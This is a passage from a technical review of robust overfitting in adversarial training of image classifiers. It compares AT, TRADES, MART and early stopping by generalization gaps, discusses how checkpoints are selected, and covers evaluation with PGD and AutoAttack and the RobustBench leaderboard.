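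| Model and checkpoint | PGD-20, as in the TRADES paper | PGD-10 of Rice and colleagues | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, best | 42.3% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| TRADES, as published | 43.4% | – | 15.1% |
| TRADES rerun, best | 44.1% | 45.0% | 15.9% |
| AT, last | – | 51.4% | 13.4% |
| TRADES rerun, last | – | 50.6% | 15.0% |

In the paper's text, the robust error of the TRADES rerun rises from 44.1% at its best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. The two figures probably come from different attacks. The repository's evaluation log gives 45.0% and 50.6% under PGD-10, and 44.1% would fit the weaker PGD-20, since the AT model's error also differs by 0.9 points between the two attacks. Under PGD-10 at both checkpoints, TRADES lost 5.6 points of robustness, not 6.5. The two checkpoints may also come from separate runs. The log lists one from around epoch 75, when TRADES's own schedule first cuts the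 learning rate, and one from around epoch 200, which only the longer schedule reaches.

The ranking depends on the checkpoint. Under PGD-10, AT leads by 1.8 points at the best checkpoints, and TRADES leads by 0.8 at the last ones. Comparing the last AT checkpoint with the best TRADES checkpoint would make TRADES look 6.4 points better. Zhang and colleagues' original comparison was probably of this kind. The AT network they compared against was 47.04% robust, close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues measured after full training, while their own model benefited from stopping early. Their paper describes 100 epochs with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 75, but the released code stops after epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint right after the first cut was the most robust.

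Early stopping also removes TRADES's advantage in boundary error, which was about 12 points lower than AT's in the original comparison. At the best checkpoints under PGD-10, it is 29.3 points for AT and 29.1 for TRADES, so AT's small lead in robustness comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. Because neither method was run more than once and the lead is one or two points, the evidence better supports a tie under PGD than a win for AT.

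Rice and colleagues ran TRADES on two networks, with two learning-rate schedules each, and saw robust overfitting in three of the four cases. The exception was PreAct ResNet-18 with TRADES's own short schedule. They attribute the exception to the smaller network's capacity and to a schedule that ends before training has converged.

In the same month, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) independently reported in *Self-Adaptive Training* that the robustness of TRADES on CIFAR-10 peaked around the first learning-rate cut and then declined. One of them, Hongyang Zhang, was the first author of the TRADES paper. From epoch 70 on, their remedy replaces each image's label in the clean cross-entropy term with a running average, updated as 90% of the old target plus 10% of the network's current prediction. It also gives less weight to images with less certain targets. This reduced the decline considerably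 and raised test robustness by 1 to 3 points. The result is consistent with the explanation that late overfitting comes from pressure to match labels that are hard to fit.

### Choosing the checkpoint without the test set

In the comparison with TRADES, Rice and colleagues picked the AT checkpoint with the lowest error on the test images, as they say Zhang and colleagues had done for TRADES. This choice leaks information from the test set into the model, so the test images no longer stand in for unseen images. Suppose twenty checkpoints all had a true robustness of 53%. On a finite test set, some would score a little higher and some a little lower by chance, so the highest score would be above 53% even though that checkpoint is no better than the others.

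The proper procedure uses a third set of images:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set, and train on the other 49,000.
2. After each epoch, attack the validation images and measure robustness on them.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest validation robustness.
4. Measure that checkpoint once on the test images.

With a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%. The lowest robust test error of any checkpoint was 46.7%, so choosing the checkpoint on the test set would have lowered the reported error by only 0.2 points.

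With only 1,000 validation images, a measured robustness of about 53% has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the 10,000 test images. But part of this error cancels when checkpoints are compared, because they are all evaluated on the same images. Robust overfitting also lowers robustness by several points, so the bad checkpoints are easy to avoid even if the choice among the good ones is partly random.

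Attacking a validation set each epoch adds little computing time. In the log above, attacking all 10,000 test images took about 52 seconds per epoch and training took about 278, so attacking 1,000 validation images would take about 5 seconds. The released code trains to the end and saves the best checkpoint along the way, so a user who wants to save computing time has to decide when further improvement has become unlikely.

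The comparison with TRADES still holds despite the leak, since both methods benefited from it. The leak matters more when comparing one paper's best test checkpoint with another's last checkpoint. Rice and colleagues urged researchers to select models on validation sets and to examine the whole learning curve.

### Learning-rate schedules

The first cut in the learning rate produces a sudden gain in robustness and then the decline. Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler schedule would keep the gain and avoid the decline, using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tried four schedules: ten small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine decrease, and a cycle in which the rate first rises and then falls to zero.

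The smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting remained, and none of their best checkpoints was as good as that of the schedule with a sharp cut. The cyclic schedule reached its best point near the end of training. Stretching it from 200 to 300 epochs made both its best and last checkpoints worse.

They also tuned the sharp cut in the learning rate. With their standard settings, the best robust test error was 46.7%. Making the cut at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 instead of 100 gave between 46.9% and 47.4%. Starting at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised the error to 51.0%. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 helped most, lowering the error to 46.0%. Modest changes to one schedule thus moved the error by about as much as the difference between AT-ES and TRADES.

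A short schedule can act as early stopping without checkpoint selection. FGSM training on a 50-epoch cyclic learning-rate schedule gave a final network with a robust test error of 53.2%, slightly better than the 53.7% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run with sharp learning-rate cuts. However, too few epochs left the network undertrained, and too many brought back robust overfitting.

### Wider networks

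In ordinary training, test error often follows a pattern called double descent. As the network grows, the error first falls, then rises, and then falls again once the network is large enough. A very large network can therefore have lower test error than a medium-sized one, even though it has more capacity to memorize training images and overfit.

Rice and colleagues looked for this pattern under attack by training wide residual networks with width factors from 1 to 20. The robust test error at the end of training showed double descent, with the second fall beginning at a width factor of about 5. This was well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images, whereas in ordinary training the second fall begins around the size at which a network can fit all its training data.

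| Width factor | Best robust test error | Last robust test error | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width improved both checkpoints, but robust overfitting remained at every size. A larger network can be more robust on new images, but training the same network for longer makes it less robust, even though both are often treated as ways of making a model more complex. Rice and colleagues concluded that neither classical statistics nor the newer double descent account fully explains robust overfitting.

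### Other remedies for overfitting

Early stopping is one of several standard ways to prevent overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried five others with AT on a PreAct ResNet-18, tuning the settings of most of them:

- An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss.
- An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds the sum of their squares.
- Cutout blanks out random squares, as in Carmon and colleagues' experiments.
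- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels.
- Extra unlabeled images come with pseudo-labels, as in RST. They used Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images, but with the AT loss instead of TRADES.

| Method | Best robust test error | Last robust test error | Clean error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) | 18.2% |
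| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.4% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 19.0% |
| Extra unlabeled images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 17.2% |

The paper's appendix gives 51.4% instead of 55.2% for the last checkpoint with the L2 penalty. By either figure, the penalty did worse than early stopping.

Strong weight penalties removed the robust generalization gap, but only because the networks fitted the training images badly, and their robust test error was higher than with early stopping. Weaker penalties allowed a better fit, but robust overfitting returned. Cutout reduced the late decline in test robustness, and larger blanked-out squares reduced it more, but none eliminated it. Mixup largely prevented the decline, but its test error fluctuated from epoch to epoch and never settled below the level early stopping had reached.

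Combining cutout, mixup or an L2 penalty with early stopping changed the best robust error by at most 0.4 points, so Rice and colleagues saw no significant benefit. However, cutout lowered the clean error by 1.8 points while matching the robust error of early stopping alone, and the L2 penalty lowered the clean error by 3.3 points. Clean accuracy can easily change by a point between neighboring epochs, so the 1.8-point difference may be partly chance.

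In September 2020, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried another remedy, knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions (*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*).

### How far the claim reaches

According to the paper, early stopping matches "virtually all" recent algorithmic improvements over adversarial training. The introduction to the code in *robust overfitting* extends the claim to all of them, and Chen and colleagues later restated it as applying to most.

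The direct evidence is for TRADES, which Rice and colleagues reran, attacking both models in the same way and following both to the end of training. They say early stopping can also match the gains of three other approaches, which they did not rerun. Logit pairing penalizes differences between the network's raw scores, feature denoising adds filters inside the network, and matrix estimation reconstructs parts of the image. For these methods, the claim relies on TRADES having the best published results at the time, so a baseline that matched TRADES would at least match anything weaker. This inference about published scores is sensible, but it leaves open whether the other methods would improve on AT if they had the same training settings and a well-chosen checkpoint.

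The claim is also limited to the maximum norm. In the Euclidean setting on CIFAR-10, the best TRADES checkpoint had a robust test error of 53.6%, compared with 28.4% for AT. Rice and colleagues found no published TRADES settings for that norm and used the attack settings that had worked for AT, so this result is weak evidence of what TRADES could achieve there.

Rice and colleagues did not include MART in their comparison. At Wang and colleagues' best checkpoints, the robust test error under PGD-20 was 41.4% for MART and 43.6% for TRADES, so the 42.3% that Rice and colleagues reported for AT-ES would fall between them. But 42.3% is also 5 points lower than Wang and colleagues' error for AT, although both groups selected the best checkpoint. Early stopping alone therefore can't explain why AT did so well for Rice and colleagues. Other training settings must have contributed, and later comparisons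 matched these settings and used stronger attacks than PGD.

Rice and colleagues acknowledge one exception, which is extra data. With the added images, the best checkpoint reached a robust test error of 40.2%, 6.5 points lower than early stopping achieved with the same network and only the labeled images. The average over the last five epochs was 47.1%, about the same as for early stopping alone. The two figures differ because the test error fluctuated by almost 10 points even after the training error had leveled off, so choosing a good checkpoint was still necessary. The smoothed test error stayed fairly flat, which rules out robust overfitting as the cause.

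Most of the fluctuation in the curve reflects real differences between checkpoints, because sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a point. Picking the lowest point should therefore not exaggerate the benefit much, and a validation set should also be able to find a good checkpoint. In Carmon and colleagues' results, RST gained 8.4 points over an early-stopped TRADES model on the same network. New images change which networks a training run can produce, while early stopping only selects among them.

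The size of the gain in this experiment is harder to confirm. The script for it in *robust overfitting* loads the pseudo-labels but pairs the extra images with the labels of unrelated CIFAR-10 images. Training on mismatched labels is unlikely to give the lowest error in the table, so the published run probably used a different version of the script.

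## The four methods side by side, from 2020: training robustness, gap and test robustness

In 2020, Wu, Xia and Wang measured the training and test robustness of AT, TRADES, MART, RST and AT-ES in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, using a 200-epoch schedule, and attacked the networks with PGD-10.

AT had the largest robust generalization gap of the five. AT-ES had the smallest gap, but not the highest test robustness. Wu and colleagues give numbers only for AT and, in part, for AT-ES. They show TRADES, MART and RST only as bars in a chart, so readers can see that these methods' gaps fall between those of AT and AT-ES, but not by how many points they differ.

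### AT-ES compared with AT

| Model | Training robustness | Gap (points) | Test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT after 200 epochs | 84% | 41 | 43% |
| AT-ES | about 60% | about 8 | about 52% |
| Change | −24 | −33 | +9 |

Putting the changes into the identity for test robustness gives

$$\Delta R_{\text{test}} = \Delta R_{\text{train}} - \Delta\,\text{gap} = -24 - (-33) = +9.$$

AT-ES stops adversarial training earlier, which narrows the gap by 33 points. Of these, 24 points reflect training robustness that the network had not yet acquired, and only the other 9 appear as higher robustness on new images.

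The figure of 9 is probably right to within a point. In five other runs with the same type of network, tested with PGD-20, Wu and colleagues found 52.8% test robustness at the best checkpoint and 44.4% at the last, a difference of 8.4 points.

The other two changes depend on how long the unstopped run continues. In the training log that Rice and colleagues released, which ends after 110 epochs, early stopping lowered training robustness by only 7.6 points and narrowed the gap by 12.1. AT's gap grows as it trains past its best point, so any competing method seems to reduce the gap more when compared with a longer AT run.

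### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a method has higher test robustness than AT-ES although its gap is larger. Solving the identity for training robustness gives

$$\Delta R_{\text{train}} = \Delta R_{\text{test}} + \Delta\,\text{gap}.$$

Both terms on the right are positive, so the method's training robustness must exceed that of AT-ES by more than its test robustness does. AT-ES had the smallest gap in Wu and colleagues' comparison, so this applies to every method that had higher test robustness there. They likewise attribute the limited test robustness of AT-ES to stopping around epoch 100, when the network still fits the training images poorly under attack.

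An invented method with 75% training robustness, 54% test robustness and a gap of 21 points makes the reversal easier to see.

| Baseline | Change in training robustness | Change in gap | Change in test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT after 200 epochs | −9 | −20 | +11 |
| AT-ES | +15 | +13 | +2 |

The method's gain over fully trained AT comes entirely from a narrower gap, while its lead over AT-ES comes entirely from a better fit, since its gap is wider than that of AT-ES. Both rows describe the same network, so a claim that a method "closes the gap" means little without a stated baseline.

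AT-ES is the more useful baseline for someone choosing a method, since early stopping requires almost no extra computation. But TRADES and MART also lose test robustness late in training, so a comparison that stops only AT early puts them at a disadvantage. A better comparison stops each method at its own best checkpoint.

### Exact figures from 2021

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) published results for a similar comparison in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, first cutting the learning rate at epoch 60, and used the best settings they found for each method. In place of RST, they trained AT with additional unlabeled images. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, using the first 1,000 test images for test robustness. To choose the checkpoint for early stopping, they ran PGD-7 every fifth epoch on the last 500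 test images, which don't overlap with those 1,000.

The table converts their error rates into robustness. The first three columns of figures describe the network at the end of training.

| Method | Training robustness | Gap (points) | Test robustness | Test robustness, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 89.3% | 52.1 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 40.9 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| MART | 79.2% | 40.2 | 39.0% | 45.3% |
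| AT with unlabeled images | 56.8% | 5.7 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

At the end of training, every alternative to AT had lower training robustness, a smaller gap and higher test robustness. TRADES and MART had almost the same gap, but TRADES had 4.3 points higher test robustness because its training robustness was 5 points higher. Relative to AT, MART narrowed the gap by 11.9 points but lost 10.1 points of training robustness, so its test robustness rose by only 1.8 points. TRADES narrowed the gap by 11.2 points and lost 5.1 points of training robustness, so its test robustness rose by 6.1 points.

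Early stopping removes most of these differences. It raises test robustness by 8.2 points for AT, 6.3 for MART and 3.3 for TRADES, which leaves the three networks within 1.3 points of one another. With 1,000 test images, each robustness figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the remaining gaps are within sampling error. Only the network trained with additional images is clearly more robust. It gained nothing from early stopping, and the RST network of Carmon and colleagues also showed no late decline.

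MART's test robustness fell by 6.3 points late in training, much more than the 1.2 points under PGD-20 in the original MART paper. The two results do not contradict each other, because the network, schedule and attack all differ, but MART's resistance to robust overfitting evidently depends on the conditions.

The network trained with unlabeled images has 5.7 points higher test robustness than AT-ES. This lead could come from higher training robustness, a smaller gap, or both. The exact contribution of each is unknown because the published table gives only test robustness for the early-stopped networks. If AT-ES has a gap of g points, its training robustness is (45.4 + g)%, while the network trained with unlabeled images has 56.8% training robustness and a gap of 5.7 points. The lead therefore comes entirely from higher training robustness if g is at most 5.7, entirely from a smaller gap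 if g is at least 11.4, and from both if g lies in between.

Wu and colleagues' figures imply a g of about 8, and the log from Rice and colleagues gives 3.7. Both values come from PGD rather than AutoAttack, and from different training runs, so they can't answer the question. For a method that uses additional images, the answer also depends on whether those images count as training images.

### Similar gaps, different robustness

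Stutz and colleagues tested many other changes to AT, and some of them show that the gap is a poor way to rank methods. One adds self-supervision, an extra task whose labels come from the images themselves. Another replaces the network's activation function, which transforms the output of each layer, with a smoother one called MiSH. A third uses AutoAugment, the learned mix of image distortions that Carmon and colleagues also tried. All figures in this table are from the end of training.

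| Method | Training robustness | Gap (points) | Test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 89.3% | 52.1 | 37.2% |
| AT with MiSH | 94.7% | 54.5 | 40.2% |
| AT with self-supervision | 55.0% | 12.1 | 42.9% |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 40.9 | 43.3% |
| AT with AutoAugment | 52.1% | 6.1 | 46.0% |
| AT with unlabeled images | 56.8% | 5.7 | 51.1% |

TRADES and AT with self-supervision are almost equally robust on test images, although their gaps differ by 29 points. AutoAugment and unlabeled images give almost the same gap, but their test robustness differs by 5 points. MiSH does the opposite of early stopping by raising training robustness by 5.4 points and widening the gap by 2.4. Test robustness therefore rises by 3 points, even though the wider gap counts as worse generalization.

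Across the experiment, models with higher test robustness at the end of training usually fit the training images less well. Stutz and colleagues sorted their models into three groups by final test robustness and averaged the results in each.

| Group | Training robustness | Test robustness | Test robustness, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 63.7% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Average | 70.5% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
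| Poor | 90.1% | 39.0% | 45.6% |

They conclude that popular variants of AT improve robustness through regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its training images fully and so prevents robust overfitting. The last column supports this for the group as a whole. Early stopping cuts the good models' lead over the poor ones from 6.7 points to 0.8, and the poor group overtakes the average one. Good methods therefore differed from poor ones mostly in how much robustness they lost late in training. The unlabeled images are an exception, because their advantage over AT-ES remains.

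These gaps are measured in accuracy, and a gap measured in loss can give a different picture. In the same experiments, the cross-entropy of AT on attacked test images rose to about 4. A classifier that assigns probability 0.1 to each of the ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so the network had become confident in wrong answers. MART reduced this loss considerably but made few more of the answers correct.

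Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 on an attacked image. Raising it to 0.05 lowers the cross-entropy from 6.9 to 3.0, but the answer is still wrong, so robustness doesn't change. MART puts extra weight on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure of, so comparing losses can make MART look better than comparing robustness does.

### The tables of Yang and colleagues

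Yang and colleagues compared AT and TRADES with a loss they call RST, using only the labeled images. The loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus a weight λ times the cross-entropy on attacked ones. It resembles the older loss that Zhang and colleagues had included in their comparison and differs from the one Carmon and colleagues used in RST. Without unlabeled images there is no self-training, so the results don't measure the value of extra data.

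They measured every network with both PGD-10 and MultiTargeted, the latter using 20 steps per class. Each entry below gives training robustness, gap and test robustness, in that order. Training robustness is the sum of the published gap and test robustness.

| Loss | PGD-10 | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 93.5% / 49.9 / 43.5% | 91.1% / 49.0 / 42.1% |
| Clean plus attacked, λ = 0.5 | 75.8% / 36.3 / 39.6% | 71.1% / 32.9 / 38.2% |
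| Clean plus attacked, λ = 1 | 82.2% / 41.3 / 40.9% | 78.1% / 38.8 / 39.3% |
| Clean plus attacked, λ = 2 | 85.3% / 43.5 / 41.8% | 82.0% / 42.0 / 40.1% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.3% / 44.6 / 43.7% | 85.9% / 43.7 / 42.2% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 94.3% / 47.7 / 46.6% | 92.4% / 47.9 / 44.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.2% / 42.7 / 48.6% | 89.5% / 43.4 / 46.1% |

All three versions of the clean-plus-attacked loss have a smaller gap than AT but are less robust on the test images. At λ = 0.5, the gap under PGD-10 is 13.7 points smaller than AT's, but training robustness is 17.6 points lower, so test robustness is 3.9 points lower. Raising λ to 2 widens the gap by 7.3 points but increases training robustness by 9.5, so test robustness improves by 2.2. The low training robustness may be partly due to the learning rate, since Yang and colleagues started these runs at a tenth of the rate they used for AT and TRADES.

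The attack can change which term contributes more. For TRADES at β = 3, the lead over AT under PGD-10 is 3.1 points, with 2.3 from the smaller gap and 0.9 from higher training robustness (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Under MultiTargeted, the lead is 2.4 points, and more than half of it, 1.3 points, comes from training robustness. At β = 6, the gain comes only from the smaller gap under both attacks. These are single runs, so a one-point difference between the two terms is weak evidence about the loss.

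Yang and colleagues also used a different network from the other comparisons, the large WRN-40-10, and trained it for 120 epochs without weight decay, which probably explains why even AT reached 93% training robustness. Their gap for AT, 49.9 points, is close to the 52.1 of Stutz and colleagues but larger than the 41 of Wu and colleagues. The order of AT and TRADES at β = 6 is more informative than the size of these gaps, since both studies that give numbers find a smaller gap for TRADES.

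On Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet that Yang and colleagues reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the gap was much smaller to begin with. With a budget of 0.005, AT had 90.5% training robustness and 82.3% test robustness, a gap of 8.2 points. TRADES at β = 6 narrowed the gap to 5.3 points, but training robustness fell by about the same amount, to 87.4%, and test robustness was almost unchanged at 82.1%. Comparing only the gaps would therefore overstate the benefit of TRADES.

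### Small gaps in weak models

In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, an ordinary network has a gap of zero because PGD-10 attacks succeed on every training and test image. The gap can never exceed training robustness, since test robustness cannot fall below zero.

Two weak defenses in the same study also had small gaps. Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep changes in the loss around each image, had 21.3% test robustness under PGD-10 and a gap of 3.9 points. Locally linear regularization, which penalizes the loss for curving near an image, had 22.1% and 4.5 points. When Yang and colleagues switched to the stronger MultiTargeted attack, test robustness under locally linear regularization fell to 14.6% and the gap shrank to 1.3 points. The gap shrank because the stronger attack exposed more new errors on the training images than on the test images, so the network seemed to generalize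 better even though its measured robustness was lower.

A strong penalty can produce the same effect in a small network. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained one network with two convolutional layers and another with four, and raised β in TRADES from 3 to 6.

| Network | Change in training robustness | Change in gap | Change in test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | −3.9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
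| Four convolutional layers | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The gap shrank in both networks, but test robustness rose only in the larger one, and only slightly. The smaller network could no longer fit the training images under the heavier penalty. At β = 6, its gap was 0.4 points, the smallest of any robustly trained network in the MNIST comparison, but its test robustness was 93.7%, compared with 97.2% for AT on the same network.

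### Accounting and causes

The identity does not show why either term changed. To find out, a researcher has to change one part of training and see what happens. Yang and colleagues did this with dropout, a standard way to improve generalization that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under PGD-10 with 20% of the units switched off.

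| Loss | Change in training robustness | Change in gap | Change in test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | −6.3 | −5.9 | −0.4 |
| Clean plus attacked, λ = 2 | −12.0 | −10.5 | −1.5 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | −10.3 | −12.6 | +2.4 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | −12.4 | −16.2 | +3.7 |

Dropout narrowed the gap for all four losses but improved test robustness only with TRADES. With the clean-plus-attacked loss, the gap shrank by more than 10 points, but test robustness did not improve because training robustness fell by even more. Narrowing the gap therefore does not guarantee better test robustness, even with the same technique and network.

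On SVHN, with a dropout rate of 50%, test robustness rose for all four losses, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. AT improved from 54.2% to 57.9%, and its gap fell from 25.7 to 6.5 points. Based on these results, Yang and colleagues recommend combining robust losses with dropout. The evidence is good for TRADES, which gained on both data sets, but mixed for AT.

The same caution applies to early stopping. Ending the run early both worsens the fit and shrinks the gap, and choosing a different checkpoint cannot separate the two effects. The gap is training robustness minus test robustness, so saying that AT-ES is more robust "because" its gap is smaller only restates the arithmetic. An explanation would have to describe what the network learns late in training, such as the fitting of hard images, or how its weights change. Wu and colleagues proposed that a flatter weight loss landscape explains the smaller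 gaps.

### Gaps measured in 2026

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reports gaps for MART and seven later methods, but not for plain AT or TRADES. Its method, HICAT, estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the network and corrects the training target accordingly. The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses a WRN-28-10 and PGD-10. As before, training robustness is the sum of the gap and test robustness.

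| Method | Training robustness | Gap (points) | Test robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 65.8% | 9.5 | 56.3% |
| HICAT | 64.7% | 2.9 | 61.9% |

In this comparison, the gap accounts for nearly all of the differences in test robustness, because training robustness lies between 64% and 68% for all eight methods. HICAT's test robustness is 5.6 points higher than MART's because its gap is 6.7 points smaller, although its training robustness is about 1 point lower.

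MART's gap of 9.5 points is less than a quarter of the 40.2 that Stutz and colleagues found, even though the 2026 network is larger and larger networks fit their training images more easily. The most likely reason is the learning rate schedule. The 2026 runs last 100 epochs and make their first cut at epoch 80, which leaves 20 epochs for robust overfitting to develop, while Stutz and colleagues trained for 90 epochs after their first cut.

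Wu and colleagues had earlier trained AT with smoother schedules over 200 epochs, and the gap stayed within 10 points until about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule and about epoch 175 with a cyclic one. MART's training robustness in the 2026 comparison, 66%, is also much closer to that of AT-ES than to that of a fully trained network. MART's small gap is therefore little evidence that it generalizes better than the older studies suggested.

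The type of network also matters. The table gives MART's robustness under AutoAttack and its gap under PGD-10, the paper's default, for four network designs on CIFAR-10. The two columns can't be added because the attacks differ.

| Network | Gap (points) | Test robustness, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 3.6 | 44.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.6 | 49.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 5.9 | 49.6% |
| WRN-28-10 | 9.5 | 50.7% |

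The robust generalization gap and test robustness rise together across the four methods, so the network with the smallest gap is also the least robust on test data.

Similar gaps in percentage points can also be different proportions of training robustness. On CIFAR-100, MART's gap was 10.0 points, barely larger than on CIFAR-10, but its training robustness was only 42.0%. Robustness was therefore almost a quarter lower on new images than on training images, compared with a seventh lower on CIFAR-10.

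*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* also tests MART on WRN-28-10 with the 500,000 unlabeled images from Carmon and colleagues. Adding the images cut the gap from 9.5 to 8.4 points and raised robustness under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 52.3%. Both changes are much smaller than those in the 2021 comparison, where unlabeled images cut the gap of AT from 52.1 to 5.7 points. Much of the difference is probably because the short schedule had already left MART with a small gap.

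The same paper lists a gap of 9.9 points for MART on a WRN-34-10 in a comparison described as using no data augmentation. However, the clean accuracy (84.17%) and AutoAttack robustness (51.10%) in that row exactly match the 2020 MART results of Wu and colleagues, who did use augmentation. The gap may therefore belong to a differently trained network.

Recent test robustness figures are available for plain AT and TRADES, but the matching robust generalization gaps are not. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models with plain AT, TRADES and MART in a common code base. They kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 robustness from each run and averaged three runs, so their plain AT is early-stopped AT (AT-ES). Their results with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

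| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-ES | 82.9% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 52.1% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 53.6% | 46.7% |

Under PGD-10, MART's test robustness is 1.8 points higher than that of AT-ES. If MART also has the larger robust generalization gap, as in the 2020 comparison, its lead must come from higher training robustness. Under AutoAttack, the two methods are tied.

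## Fair comparison, 2020 to 2026: stronger attacks and matched training settings

In the 2026 comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, MART's lead over AT-ES disappeared under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 must have missed more adversarial examples for MART than for AT-ES. Stronger attacks reduce this measurement error. Published results also differ in training settings unrelated to the loss, and starting in 2020 several groups retrained the methods under common settings to see which differences remained.

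### Why PGD can miss adversarial examples

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures mainly to its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. With a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few steps, so running more steps does not necessarily make the attack stronger. The result also depends heavily on the step size chosen.

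PGD on the cross-entropy loss can fail when a network is very confident. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which is almost zero when the correct class has a probability near 1. For example, if a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, that class has a probability of 0.87 and PGD has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer for any image, but the probability of the correct class now rounds to 1 and the computed gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the network looks robust.

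Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defense. With the scores at their original scale, the gradient was zero for almost every color value, so PGD hardly worked. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more successful.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user:

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. It also does so if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size.
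2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same step rule with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Faulty gradients therefore cannot stop it.

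The first three take 100 steps per run. In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(z, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z contains the scores, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of them. The loss is positive only if the network is wrong. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The targeted version compares the correct class with one chosen wrong class and uses a slightly different denominator.

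The attacks run one after another, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail. This gives a lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy than averaging the four results.

Croce and Hein attacked 43 models and averaged the remaining robustness to see how much each change to PGD mattered. The middle column shows PGD with momentum at the fixed step size that most often worked best. CW is the Carlini and Wagner loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.

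| Loss used by the attack | Fixed step size | Automatic step size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

For these models, the automatic step size lowered measured robustness by 1 to 2 points, while replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered it by more than 4. Nearly all the earlier comparisons used PGD with cross-entropy, so they probably overestimated robustness.

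Croce and Hein then ran the full AutoAttack set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robustness was lower than published for all but two, and more than 10 points lower for 13. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. They run the attack themselves instead of accepting the submitters' figures, and they fix the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet under the maximum norm. They exclude three kinds of model that make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust:

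- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs
- models that make random choices when classifying
- models that solve an optimization problem for each image they classify

Researchers can design defenses that happen to resist a fixed attack, so the leaderboard marks results that look unreliable and invites attacks written for a particular model. If one of these attacks lowers a model's measured robustness further, a separate column shows the lower figure. The leaderboard also marks models trained on extra data, which Croce and colleagues say gives them a clear advantage.

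These rules standardize the attack but not the training. Each entry measures the robustness of one released network, so a good loss trained with poor settings can rank below a weaker loss trained well.

### How AutoAttack changed the order

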